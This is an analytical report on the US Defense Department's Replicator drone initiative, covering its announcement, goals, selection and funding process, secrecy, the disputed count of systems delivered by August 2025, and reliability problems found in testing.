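# The Pentagon's Replicator initiative: announcement, goals and outcomes

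## What Replicator promised, and why

Replicator was a United States Department of Defense initiative to put thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles and weapons into military use by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, who was Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2021 to 2025 and the department's second-ranking official, announced it on 28 August 2023. She wanted to counter the size of China's armed forces and to prove that the department could get a new technology into mass production in two years, which usually takes it far longer. By the deadline, the department had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

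The fullest public account is *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). Hicks, the official who launched the initiative, and Sherman, the speechwriter who argued for its name, both have a stake in the story. They treat the launch as one speech in two parts, because the first draft grew too long and they moved some of the material on Replicator to a second engagement nine days later.

Hicks set out the aim in the first part, at a defence industry conference in Washington. She called for platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", while granting that America would still need some that were "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", according to Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023). In the second, on 6 September, she explained how Replicator would work. It would not be a programme of record (an established programme with its own place in the budget) or create new bureaucracy,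 and she would ask for no new money in fiscal 2024. She named no product, but asked the audience to imagine what the department might buy, such as solar-powered sensor pods adrift at sea, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead, satellites launched dozens at a time, and groups of small aircraft.

### The target

Replicator's goal, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), was to field attritable, autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" in multiple domains within 18 to 24 months. A domain is a setting for military operations, such as air, land, sea or space.

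The deadline is the most precise part of the goal. Eighteen months ended in February 2025 and twenty-four in August, and Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says* reports that Hicks later settled on the end of August 2025. The number of systems is much less precise. Either two thousand or nine thousand would satisfy "multiple thousands", and two domains would be enough for "multiple domains". Under that wording, the department could also count a hand-launched quadcopter and a seagoing boat as one system each.

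The figure of "multiple thousands" had some basis. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for advice on force structure and emerging capabilities, reviewed existing programmes and prototypes with his team to see which were mature enough to buy within two years. Hicks and Sherman credit that analysis with shaping the phrase. The figure was therefore largely an estimate of supply, which Hicks's staff then judged sufficient for what commanders in the Pacific had asked for. The analysis behind that judgement is not public.

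It was also unclear what would count as fielding a system. A system can be on contract, meaning that the department has ordered it; delivered, meaning that a unit has received it; or fielded in the full sense, meaning that the unit also has the training and equipment to use it. Many months may pass between the first stage and the last. Hicks came closest to a definition when she took questions on 28 August and spoke of getting the systems "produced in the hands of warfighters". That excludes systems that have only been ordered, but leaves unclear whether systems in a unit's storeroom count.

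### Cheap enough to lose

"Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for an uncrewed system cheap enough that a commander can take more risk with it, which is roughly the definition in the official news story reposted as MilitarySpot's *Innovation Strategy to Counter China's Military Buildup* (2023). It need not be single-use. Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD's Replicator Program*, adds that the owner must also be able to tolerate the technology on board falling into enemy hands. If troops have to recover a crashed drone from hostile territory, they will hesitate to fly it.

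The label excluded some well-known projects. William LaPlante, the department's head of acquisition, said on launch day that the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a costlier drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, belonged in a different category, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Wants to Buy 1,000s of Small, Cheap, Autonomous Drones* (2023). Hicks expected newer designs to replace Replicator's systems after a few years.

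The military case for Replicator starts with the size of China's forces. The Pentagon estimates that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has the world's largest navy, a million ground troops and more than 2,000 combat aircraft. American forces had been shrinking because each generation of ships and aircraft cost more than the last, so the services bought fewer. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, calls this a "death spiral".

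One answer is to disperse a force's sensors and missiles. If ten ships carry all of them, an enemy who sinks one ship removes a tenth. If a thousand drones carry the same load, losing one removes a thousandth, and the enemy must find a thousand targets. Large numbers also strain defences in a way that quality does not. A layered defence that copes with dozens of incoming missiles may fail against thousands of targets arriving together.

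The other answer is cost exchange, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In a hypothetical case, a drone costs $50,000 and the interceptor missile that destroys it costs $1 million. If every interceptor hits, the defender spends $20 for each dollar the attacker loses. If only half hit, the defender fires two per drone on average and the ratio rises to 40 to 1. A thousand drones then cost the attacker $50 million, and the defender needs $2 billion worth of missiles to stop them all. The defender's stock of missiles may matter more than the money, because at that hit rate 600 interceptors would bring down about 300 drones, leaving none for the other 700.

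At other prices, the cost comparison favours the defender. If a gun stops a $50,000 drone with $2,000 of ammunition, the attacker loses $25 for every dollar the defender spends. Jamming can be worse still for the attacker, since one transmitter that breaks a control link or drowns out satellite navigation may disable many drones at almost no extra cost for each. Longer range also makes drones more expensive, because it requires more fuel, a bigger airframe and long-distance communications. If these raise the price of a drone to $1.5 million, a $1 million interceptor that hits first time costs less than the drone it destroys. A short-range drone avoids that expense, but a ship or aircraft must carry it towards the battle, and the enemy can attack that instead. Even when the cost ratio favours the attacker, a defender will willingly spend $1 million to save a warship, as long as it has missiles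 left.

### Ukraine and the Pacific

Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone costs around $100,000, and Scharre reports that Ukrainian defenders often left it alone to save scarce surface-to-air missiles. Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial models. Constant surveillance from the air made it harder for either army to gather troops for a surprise attack. Hicks drew the parallel with Ukraine on 6 September, saying such systems could help "a determined defender stop a larger aggressor", a description that also fits Taiwan.

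Ukraine is a weaker guide to a war over Taiwan because the distances are much greater. In Ukraine, a soldier can launch a small quadcopter from a trench a few kilometres from its target. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the American bases on Guam are about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Caitlin Lee of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, cautioned on the day of the announcement that not every lesson from Ukraine would carry over, and the Congressional Research Service still listed range and bad weather as open questions in January 2026. The United States could put the drones in place before a war. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Can It Work?* (2024), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, suggested Luzon in the Philippines, Japan's Sakishima Islands or Taiwan itself. The United States would need another government's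 consent to use any of these sites.

### The second aim

Hicks said from the start that the name meant the department would replicate the method as well as the drones, "so we can scale whatever's relevant in the future again and again and again".

The method was meant to cross what defence officials call the valley of death, where a working prototype fails to become a product that the military funds and buys in quantity. In 2021 Hicks had ordered a map of the department's route from research to use. It showed several such valleys, and by 2023 she thought the one between prototype and large-scale production was the hardest. According to Greenwalt, once a technology is mature, the formal requirement takes two to three years, the budget process another three, the competition for a contract almost two, and the production line 18 to 24 months, for a total of eight to ten years.

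The Pentagon had bought equipment faster before. As Secretary of Defense during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Robert Gates forced through the purchase of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles against the advice of his senior officials. The Marine Corps manager of that programme later attributed its success to unwavering support from the top and an almost unlimited budget. Replicator had the same kind of support but not that kind of budget.

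In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, proposed a big bet on one capability that could be won quickly and in public and would push the rest of the bureaucracy to change. Her colleagues called it first a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". The charter that followed had the department's senior innovation committee take on one operational gap at a time, in 18-month sprints, starting with cheap drones. *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), by the Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated the work, describes Replicator as a department-wide process and the drones as its first iteration. The department might meet the drone target under weekly pressure from the deputy secretary without changing how it worked afterward, or it might miss the target by the deadline but keep using the shortcuts.

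### Announcing first, choosing later

Hicks set the target in public before anyone had selected a system. She and Sherman say they wanted to stop anyone in the department from weakening or delaying the idea. Hicks had watched the Navy scale back its plan for a carrier-launched surveillance and strike drone over several years until it became a refuelling tanker. Congress had also set a goal, in its defence policy act for fiscal 2001, that a third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet should be uncrewed by 2010, but nothing close to that happened.

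So Hicks's office circulated the committee's charter for agreement without the name or the subject of the first sprint. The Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and senior White House staff saw the speech in advance. Key staff of the service secretaries received the full text the evening before. After that, by one account, there would be "no going back".

Announcing the target without open consultation protected it, at least in the sense that the wording survived. The claim that consultation would have killed it is an inference from older programmes. The drawbacks were clearer. Manufacturers wanted to know which systems the department would buy, and there was no answer yet. Hicks had also warned that she would be "cagey" about details to keep them from China. Greenwalt pointed out that companies invest in factories and parts once they see demand, and above all contracts,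 so every month without that information left less time in a schedule of at most 24 months. Because the initiative had to use existing funds, he also expected the services to manipulate it by putting forward pet projects that were not ready or by hiding ready ones for fear of losing their money.

### The hearing of October 2023

On 19 October a House Armed Services subcommittee questioned three think-tank analysts about the initiative. No Pentagon official testified. The chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, complained that about a tenth of the 18 months had passed and that Congress and industry still had no details. He said he wanted the effort to work but would have preferred a crash programme for long-range missiles, and he feared that Replicator would take money from them.

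Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security made the strongest case in favour. He thought the United States would need large numbers of cheap systems to prevail in a war with China, and he valued the practice the department would get at buying quickly. But he warned that the bureaucracy tends to add requirements and make each machine more survivable, which raises the price until the machine is no longer attritable. He also told the subcommittee that even if Replicator met every goal, it would not match Ukraine, which was fielding tens of thousands of drones.

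William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute liked the idea but doubted the schedule. He wrote that the acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in narrow cases outside the normal rules. His approach overlapped with that of Hicks, who had promised to use existing authorities. These included the fast routes he recommended, such as "other transactions", contracts that are exempt from most procurement rules and can take as little as 30 days. But she left the buying to the military services. Senate appropriators preferred this, and she believed that earlier central task forces had changed little once they closed. Greenwalt thought that an effort that stayed inside the acquisition and budget bureaucracy would fail. When Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what success should look like in a year, Greenwalt said that troops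 should have the equipment and already be suggesting improvements.

Clark criticized the goal itself. In his written testimony, which the Hudson Institute titled *House Armed Services Committee*, he argues that the United States would keep losing a contest of mass because China would be fighting close to home and could field targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. He thinks the department should work on connecting existing drones to each other and to the rest of the force, instead of spending years on more sophisticated ones. He compares the two approaches to a warehouse that rearranges the work around simple robotic carts and one that tries to build a robot able to replace a worker.

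In his written answers after the hearing, Clark described how an invasion fleet could handle each type of drone separately. It could sweep undersea drones like mines, stop surface drones with guns, and ignore small aircraft that cannot do much harm to a large troop transport. If the fleet faced all of them together, it would have to switch on its defences, which would make it easier for long-range missiles to find. If Clark was right, the department could field thousands of drones on time and still gain very little, because counting them does not measure whether they work together.

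### What "autonomous" meant

Clark thought "autonomous" was an overstatement, since uncrewed systems depend on other forces for things like navigation and supply. Several of Hicks's examples were sensors or cargo carriers with no weapon. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governed those that did carry one. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023; Scharre had led the group that drafted it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

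Critics attacked that gap. Klare's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) quotes Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch objecting to "outsourcing killing to machines". In March 2024, Public Citizen's *ADA2 Killer Robots Letter* (2024) urged the department to make clear that Replicator would involve no autonomous weapons. Hicks had given her answer the previous autumn: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop", as The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* (2023) reported. Her answer doesn't address Wareham's objection to machines selecting who dies, because an officer can be fully responsible for a weapon whose sensors made that selection.

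Klare also reports a practical concern that software rushed into service would cause accidents. His main source, an executive at the drone maker Shield AI, was talking about the collaborative combat aircraft, which LaPlante had already distinguished from Replicator, so the warning applies only indirectly to Replicator's cheaper systems. Clark told the subcommittee that the directive's requirements would be hard to meet in any case, because operators would need a real chance to decide whether a given system used lethal force. That would require command-and-control software that the department would have to keep updating long after units received the vehicles.

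## How the systems were chosen, paid for and bought

Hicks had promised thousands of systems within 24 months without naming one. The department therefore had to work out what commanders needed, what industry could build and who would pay, all at the same time. The committee in charge was the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group (DISG), which Hicks chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It first met on 28 September 2023, a month after the announcement. (Hicks and Sherman give the year as 2025 by mistake.)

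The service secretaries and the heads of the combatant commands sat on the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group (DISG), according to Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (2025). The three Harvard graduate students interviewed 29 people in government, industry and academia, and one of the students had worked at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). At the first meeting, some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing anything, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with the service's other plans. Some combatant commands offered lists of systems they had already tried out. The DISG then met quarterly, a working group under DIU director Doug Beck met monthly, and smaller teams met daily or weekly.

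### From a commander's need to an order

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) described a three-step selection process in November 2023. US Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which directs American forces in the region, identified the missions it wanted help with. The military services nominated systems from their existing programmes that might suit those missions. DIU and the working group then judged the nominations. A system had to meet a need that commanders had stated, be mature or close to it, and have a route to large-scale production.

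To judge whether industry could deliver, DIU staff also estimated how many units each production line could make and what each unit would cost, and checked whether the department had a contract it could use to order quickly. Budget officials added up the cost of buying and fielding everything and looked for funding gaps. The DISG co-chairs approved the final list, and the services placed most of the orders.

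The department's early steps normally take one to two years because each office waits for the one before it. Hicks wanted a first list by December, so the teams worked in parallel. When a command, the Joint Staff and a service all had to confirm a need, they joined one secure call instead of passing a memo between offices for weeks. Hicks distinguished this from starting production before the design is finished, a practice that has hurt fighter programmes. The worst result of doing the paperwork in parallel is wasted staff time, such as time spent studying a factory whose drone INDOPACOM then rejects.

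Hicks also skipped the formal process for approving requirements. DIU still needed approved requirements to secure funding, so it later asked the Joint Staff to find existing ones that fitted. Haley and colleagues report that this is common in rapid purchases, and they see little risk in it for commercial products. But a requirement is supposed to test whether a purchase is worth making, and it is a weaker test when officials look for it after choosing the product. In July 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General opened an evaluation of how well the services and DIU had matched their choices to INDOPACOM's needs (*Project Announcement*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service described the evaluation as still ongoing in January 2026.

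### DIU and the services

Hicks wanted DIU to coordinate because a programme needed approval from many offices, any of which could block it. DIU's director had reported directly to the Secretary of Defense since April 2023, so he could quickly raise disputes with the Secretary. His staff knew the commercial firms, and Congress let DIU spend part of its money on research, purchases or maintenance as it saw fit. Aditi Kumar moved to DIU as principal deputy director to run what Hicks called the "engine room".

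The services kept their programmes, which satisfied Senate appropriators and left the buying with the people who would have to train the crews, write the tactics and pay for repairs once the systems arrived. But Haley and colleagues found that the late notice of Replicator had delayed the services' planning for all those tasks.

DIU ran its own competitions for products that no service had on order. It publishes a short description of a problem and gives companies about ten days to answer with up to five pages or 15 slides. It invites the companies with the best responses to pitch, then negotiates an "other transaction" agreement with the winners. These agreements carry few standard terms, so officials must negotiate matters such as intellectual property, and the department has too few people with the experience to do that well.

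The process is fast by Pentagon standards but slower than DIU intends. *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023. DIU aimed to make an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, but it missed that target 85 percent of the time and took about 172 days on average, almost a quarter of Replicator's schedule. For Replicator, DIU asked for small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and had made awards by August, which left the winners about a year to build them. DIU also reported that only 51 percent of its projects with a completed prototype had led to production. Replicator needed more than half its candidates to reach production, which was a good reason to favour products that were already on sale.

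GAO also found that DIU could not tell whether its new strategy, DIU 3.0, was working. The strategy was to use commercial technology to fill the military's most critical gaps. DIU had planned to set measurable goals for it by February 2024 but had none by September, when officials said they were focusing on carrying it out. Without goals, they had not decided what data to collect. GAO made six recommendations, and DIU accepted them. The audit covered DIU as a whole, and Replicator did have a target number and a deadline. But the department was relying on DIU to show that the method could be repeated, and a count of drones would not show which parts of the method had saved time.

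### The two tranches

Hicks approved the first batch, Replicator 1.1, shortly before Christmas 2023 and sent some nominations back for more work. The department announced the batch in May 2024 but named only one system in it, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. This small armed drone circles until its operator picks a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Switchblade 600 had been on the market since 2020. The Army already used it and wanted more after seeing what such weapons did in Ukraine.

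Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the second batch, Replicator 1.2, in the summer of 2024. The November announcement covered air and maritime systems and their supporting software (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*, 2024). One of the systems was Anduril's Altius-600, which troops can launch from the air, land or sea to watch an area or attack a target (Rosenberg, *US DoD announces new round of Replicator unmanned aerial vehicle selections*). The Army was to get two small reconnaissance drones for its companies, which have roughly 100 to 200 soldiers each. These were Anduril's Ghost-X, which looks like a miniature helicopter and which DefenseScoop describes as quiet and modular, and Performance Drone Works' C-100 quadcopter.

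The second batch also included the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a cheap design that resembles a small cruise missile. Four companies were building prototypes, according to EX2, and the department planned to mass-produce some of them. The Congressional Research Service says Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, was also reportedly chosen, but officials have not confirmed this.

Ghost-X and the C-100 are an odd fit for the Pacific's distances. They could help soldiers or marines defend an island, but they could not reach an invasion fleet from Guam. The department kept other selections secret, so those it disclosed may not be typical.

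In November 2024 the department said it had considered more than 500 companies for contracts and major subcontracts across both batches. More than 30 hardware and software companies had won awards, with over 50 subcontractors. Three-quarters of the winners were "non-traditional" contractors, and many of them had never had a contract with the department before. The law defines that term largely by whether a firm has recently done defence work under the government's full cost-accounting rules, so a company can qualify after years of military sales. The three-quarters is also a share of companies, not dollars, so the non-traditional contractors could have received very little of the money if a few large orders took most of it.

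### Software for mixed groups of drones

By early 2024 officials had decided that the second batch should focus on software. Captain Alex Campbell, who ran DIU's naval portfolio, said the aim was to make the different platforms work together (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon’s Replicator effort will focus on software next*). Clark had called for the same thing at the October hearing.

Without shared software, each type of drone has its own control station and operators. A reconnaissance drone that spots a ship cannot pass the location to another company's armed drone unless a person relays it. That may be manageable with ten drones, but a thousand would need a huge number of operators and heavy radio traffic, which an enemy would try to jam. The department chose seven companies to work on the problem. Some of the software was meant to keep messages moving when links fail, and the rest to let a commander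 give one task to a mixed group of drones, which would divide it among themselves.

DIU tried to buy this software separately from the vehicles. More companies could then compete to write it, and an update could give an old drone new abilities. But Haley and colleagues point out that when a drone fails, the vehicle maker and the software maker each have a reason to blame the other. Manufacturers that build whole systems told them that a drone would be more reliable if one company controlled both the vehicle and the software.

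*Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024) reports that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the department's use of data and AI, supplied tools to check that the systems performed as expected. Hicks had chosen the first vehicles in December 2023, but the department did not announce the software winners until the following November, with nine months left. This order made the job harder because the winners' software had to connect machines that other companies had designed without that software in mind.

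### The money

Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won’t Need New Funding* reported that Replicator had no budget line or new money of its own and depended on existing programmes that the department could expand. Hicks's staff expected to spend about $500 million in the first year. This would come from the budgets of the chosen systems and from reprogramming, which means moving money that Congress has already appropriated for something else. The fiscal 2025 budget would supply another $500 million. Hicks disclosed the $1 billion total in March 2024, Robertson reported in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*.

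This plan assumed that Congress would pass its budgets roughly on time. Congress did not pass the fiscal 2024 budget until March 2024, almost six months late. Until then the department worked under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely holds spending to the previous year's amounts and budget lines. It therefore asked to reprogramme $300 million, or move it between budget lines. For procurement that year, it needed the consent of four congressional committees to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less.

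In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. The Congressional Research Service treats this as additional to the $300 million, which would make $500 million. Hicks and Sherman, however, say that Senate appropriators did not wait for all four committees to debate the request, but cancelled the funds that the department had offered to give up and appropriated them again for Replicator in the act. If so, the two figures refer to the same money. Hicks and Sherman also say the public figure was deliberately lower than the true one.

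The department's May 2024 announcement, published in Seapower as *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024), supports their version. It puts the year's funding at about $500 million. About $300 million of that came from the act, in support of the reprogramming request, and the department found the rest elsewhere in its budget. Adding $300 million to $200 million therefore probably gives the right total, though the reasoning is wrong. DIU's budget rose to $983 million that year, but that money paid for all of DIU's work, not just Replicator.

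For fiscal 2025, the department requested $500 million for Replicator and classified where the money appeared in the budget. A Navy admiral told reporters that his service's request included Replicator projects, but the Navy later said he had confused them with other projects. Congress then funded the whole year through a continuing resolution instead of regular appropriations.

Congress provided replacement funding in July 2025 in a law passed through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. The law included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems and for preventing delays in their delivery, which Hicks and Sherman think filled the gap. The president signed it eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, too late to pay for much that could arrive in time. In April, Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had put Replicator's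 spending so far at $500 million. Hicks and Sherman also estimate, from their own reading of the budget lines, that the law as a whole put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding Replicator 1's capabilities. They do not expect officials to confirm this estimate.

One figure in their account is wrong. They quote Hicks as saying in November 2023 that Replicator would cost "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget. At $500 million a year, it would cost about 0.06 percent of the roughly $850 billion budget, whereas half a percent would be $4.25 billion. She may have meant 0.05 percent, or $425 million.

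The $1 billion total gives a rough idea of what the department could afford per system. If all of it had gone on vehicles, it would have bought 2,000 at an average of $500,000 each, 4,000 at $250,000 or 10,000 at $100,000. These quantities are illustrative, since the real ones are classified. Some of the money also went on software, testing and integration, which left less for each vehicle. However, Hicks told the sponsors of new systems in the second batch to find their own money, so some purchases may fall outside the $1 billion.

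Accounts differ on how the services reacted to paying for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman write that sponsors in the second batch did not seem to mind paying. Haley and colleagues, whose interviewees included people from the services, found that resistance peaked when the services learned they would fund much of Replicator at other programmes' expense. Both accounts could be true, because a service that volunteers a system under the second rule has already decided that the system is worth the money.

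Gallagher had feared that the money would come from long-range missiles. Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that the department would not touch munitions "critical to the fight", and that Replicator would complement them. She and Sherman say the department took the money from less important accounts whose funds were going unspent. Gallagher seemed reassured after a classified briefing and told a reporter that Replicator was "moving in the right direction". Outsiders cannot easily check where the money came from, because the department has not published a list of what it gave up for Replicator.

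### Secrecy

Hicks publicised Replicator's purpose and deadline but kept secret most of the systems, the quantities and, at first, the cost. She thought the announcement would help to deter China, but that details would help Chinese spies and military planners. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television ran a programme about Replicator that featured a hologram of Hicks. A year later, she noted that Chinese commentators were calling the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Deterrence depends on being believed, and the secrecy made it harder to prove these commentators wrong.

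The delay between choosing the first systems and announcing them also had practical causes. The department needed a guide setting out which facts were classified, but found that DIU had no authority to write one. The Strategic Capabilities Office wrote it instead, finishing in the spring of 2024. The department also checked each company's cybersecurity before naming it publicly.

Companies were still waiting for details in December 2023. After Hicks met industry leaders in California that month, several executives complained anonymously to Politico, whose headline used the words "disorganized and confusing". Christian Brose, a senior executive at Anduril, which later won several Replicator awards, publicly told the critics to help or keep quiet. DIU wanted to name more systems than the department allowed, because its job was to win private firms' confidence.

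Members of Congress could learn more, but only in private. Hicks was already discussing Replicator with them in classified sessions by November 2023, according to Roque's *Pentagon to pick first Replicator drone tranche by mid-December, though secrecy abound*. The department sent Congress a classified spending plan in February 2024, and DIU gave dozens of briefings. Some members still said they had trouble getting information. Appropriators kept asking for updates, which took more of DIU's time than it had expected. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require regular reports or ask GAO to review the initiative.

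Hicks and Sherman now concede that disclosing the total cost and the funding strategy earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. The security case for hiding the total was weak, because China could not have learned which drones the Pentagon would buy from a figure of $1 billion over two years. Hicks also kept quiet because House appropriators had proposed a $1 billion fund for DIU that might have paid for Replicator. She feared that senators who disliked such funds would reject it if she linked it to the program.

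## How many systems arrived by August 2025, and what slowed them

The department classified the number of systems it planned to field and the number it received. The Washington Times (2025) found that even some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts did not know the target. The stated goal of "multiple thousands" must mean at least 2,000, so a reliable count below that on 31 August 2025 would show that the department missed it. A figure for orders, or one from months earlier, would be weaker evidence.

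T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until about June 2025, made the most detailed public claim. He spoke on 21 August at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Hicks and Sherman record the statements by Hicks and by Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025. Haley and colleagues report DIU's statement.

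| Date | Speaker | Interest | Claim | Unit of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Hicks | Launched Replicator | Troops had received the first systems | Deliveries, no number |
| January 2025 | Hicks, days before leaving office | Launched Replicator | "On track to meet our stated goal" | None; a forecast |
| June 2025 | Hegseth | Was asking Congress to fund thousands more | "Enormous strides toward" delivering and fielding multiple thousands | Progress, no number |
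| August 2025 | DIU | Ran the initiative | On track to deliver the planned quantity | Deliveries against a secret number |
| August 2025 | Allen | Had directed Replicator 1 | Hundreds delivered by the time he left, thousands more on contract | Deliveries and orders, separately |
| January 2026 | Congressional Research Service | Advises Congress; no stake in Replicator | Only hundreds fielded by summer 2025 | Systems "fielded", on one former official's word |

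DIU sent Hicks weekly reports, so she was well informed in January, but the deadline was still more than seven months away. Hegseth's word "toward" would have been accurate whether the department had 300 systems or 3,000. Allen was the only person who worked on the initiative to give even a rough number of deliveries. He called the result "a win and sort of mission accomplished", so he had no reason to understate the number.

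### Where "hundreds" comes from

Several publications give the figure of "hundreds", but most of them trace back to Allen. The Congressional Research Service cites an unnamed former official, and its link leads to Brookings (2025), the web page for the panel on which Allen spoke. Allen said that his team had *delivered* hundreds by the time he left, whereas the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department had *fielded* only hundreds by summer 2025. The figure leaves out whatever arrived between June and the end of August.

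The Washington Times wrote in November 2025 that Replicator seemed to have fielded "only hundreds", quoting an earlier edition of the same Congressional Research Service report. Haley and colleagues cite a DIU official who said the department had received "hundreds" of Switchblades. This may be a separate statement from Allen's, or it may be his remark narrowed to one product.

DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* may have independent evidence. It attributes the figure to "several current and former defense officials" but names only Allen. The Pentagon declined to give the outlet any figures. The public evidence for "hundreds" therefore comes from one well-placed named source and perhaps a few unnamed ones.

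### On contract, delivered, fielded

If orders count, the department probably met its goal, because Allen said it had put thousands of systems on contract. Nobody can check this from public records, since the size and number of the contracts are secret. Counting orders is also the easiest test to pass, and Hicks ruled it out on launch day when she spoke of systems in the hands of troops.

If the goal is measured by deliveries, the department probably missed it. If Allen left in mid-June and "hundreds" meant 999, the most it can mean, the department had received about 18 systems a week since the first deliveries in May 2024. To reach 2,000 by 31 August, it would have needed another 1,001 in eleven weeks, or 91 a week. Production usually speeds up as a factory gains experience, and Allen said that systems were still coming off the line, so a fivefold increase is possible. But no official has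 reported one, and a lower starting figure would require a larger increase. Without such an increase, DIU's claim in August that it was on track is hard to reconcile with Allen's numbers.

The result is worse if only systems with trained users count, because a unit cannot field a drone it has not received. The first units had finished training on their new equipment by August 2024, according to Hicks and Sherman. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. It received Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator, and in exercises the commander found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour going through a list of remaining problems with the Replicator office.

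That commander had just shown the drones to Hegseth in Poland, but Replicator was mainly meant to equip forces in the Pacific. An Army photograph published by DefenseScoop shows soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division training with the Switchblade 600 in Hawaii. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, told the same panel that the services must also supply their training bases, sometimes before anyone else. Systems sent to those bases would count as delivered but would not add to what a commander in the Pacific could use.

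More systems may have arrived since the deadline. Asked about Replicator in December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads INDOPACOM, quoted the film *Young Frankenstein*: "It's alive." He added that his forces were exercising with it and had made "even greater strides" in recent months. INDOPACOM is the main customer, so his account is good evidence that the work continued, but he did not say how many systems had arrived. Hicks and Sherman think the department may have reached the goal by the time they wrote in June 2026, but they "cannot say for sure" whether it did so by August 2025. Both had left the Pentagon in January 2025 and had only public information about what followed.

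### Faults in the machines and the software

On 26 September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had fallen short and that some of its systems were unreliable. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* describes the Journal's sources as people "familiar with the situation", so readers cannot judge what those people saw or wanted. DroneXL, a drone news site, summarised the Journal's main findings.

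An uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies lost its steering and drifted. A drifting boat can endanger other ships or be recovered by an enemy, so a navy would hesitate to accept a batch of them. A single breakdown does not show how often the boats fail, but repeated voyages before the bulk order would have. If a boat fails on one voyage in ten, it has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 29 voyages without a failure, so 29 clean runs would have been good evidence of a lower failure rate. Technical problems also delayed the launch of an Anduril drone, but this is weaker evidence because delays are common in tests of new aircraft.

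Target-recognition software, which picks out ships in images from a boat's sensors, failed on uncrewed boats during military drills. When it fails, an operator has to watch the video instead, which also ties up a radio link. Engineers could have looked for the weakness ashore by running the software on recordings it had never processed, with rain, glare and rough seas, and counting the ships it missed. Allen said almost all current AI does badly in situations unlike its training data. He also said the department's data were so scattered that his team spent about six months gathering them before the main work on autonomy could begin.

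The department also learned only after buying BlackSea's reconnaissance boats that they lacked the range for the Pacific. This fault would not have lowered the number of systems delivered. It should also have been the easiest to find, because engineers can estimate range from fuel capacity and fuel use, then confirm it with one long run carrying a full load.

INDOPACOM's needs were supposed to guide every choice, so someone either missed the shortfall or accepted it. The inspector general's evaluation, still under way in January 2026, could show which, but it might not establish how many systems arrived.

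Other faults did reduce the number of deliveries. The department considered about a dozen systems, and three of those it selected were still in development. A manufacturer cannot mass-produce a design that is still changing. The usual check is to have the company build a small batch with its actual production line and suppliers before anyone plans on receiving thousands.

Kumar, DIU's former principal deputy director, said at Brookings that DIU had known about this risk and accepted it. It backed some new firms that "may not get to hundreds or thousands in your time frame" because it wanted more manufacturers in the long run. That aim was reasonable, but it conflicted with the public promise of thousands within two years. DIU could have pursued both if the mature systems alone had been enough to reach the target, but officials have not published the numbers needed to check this.

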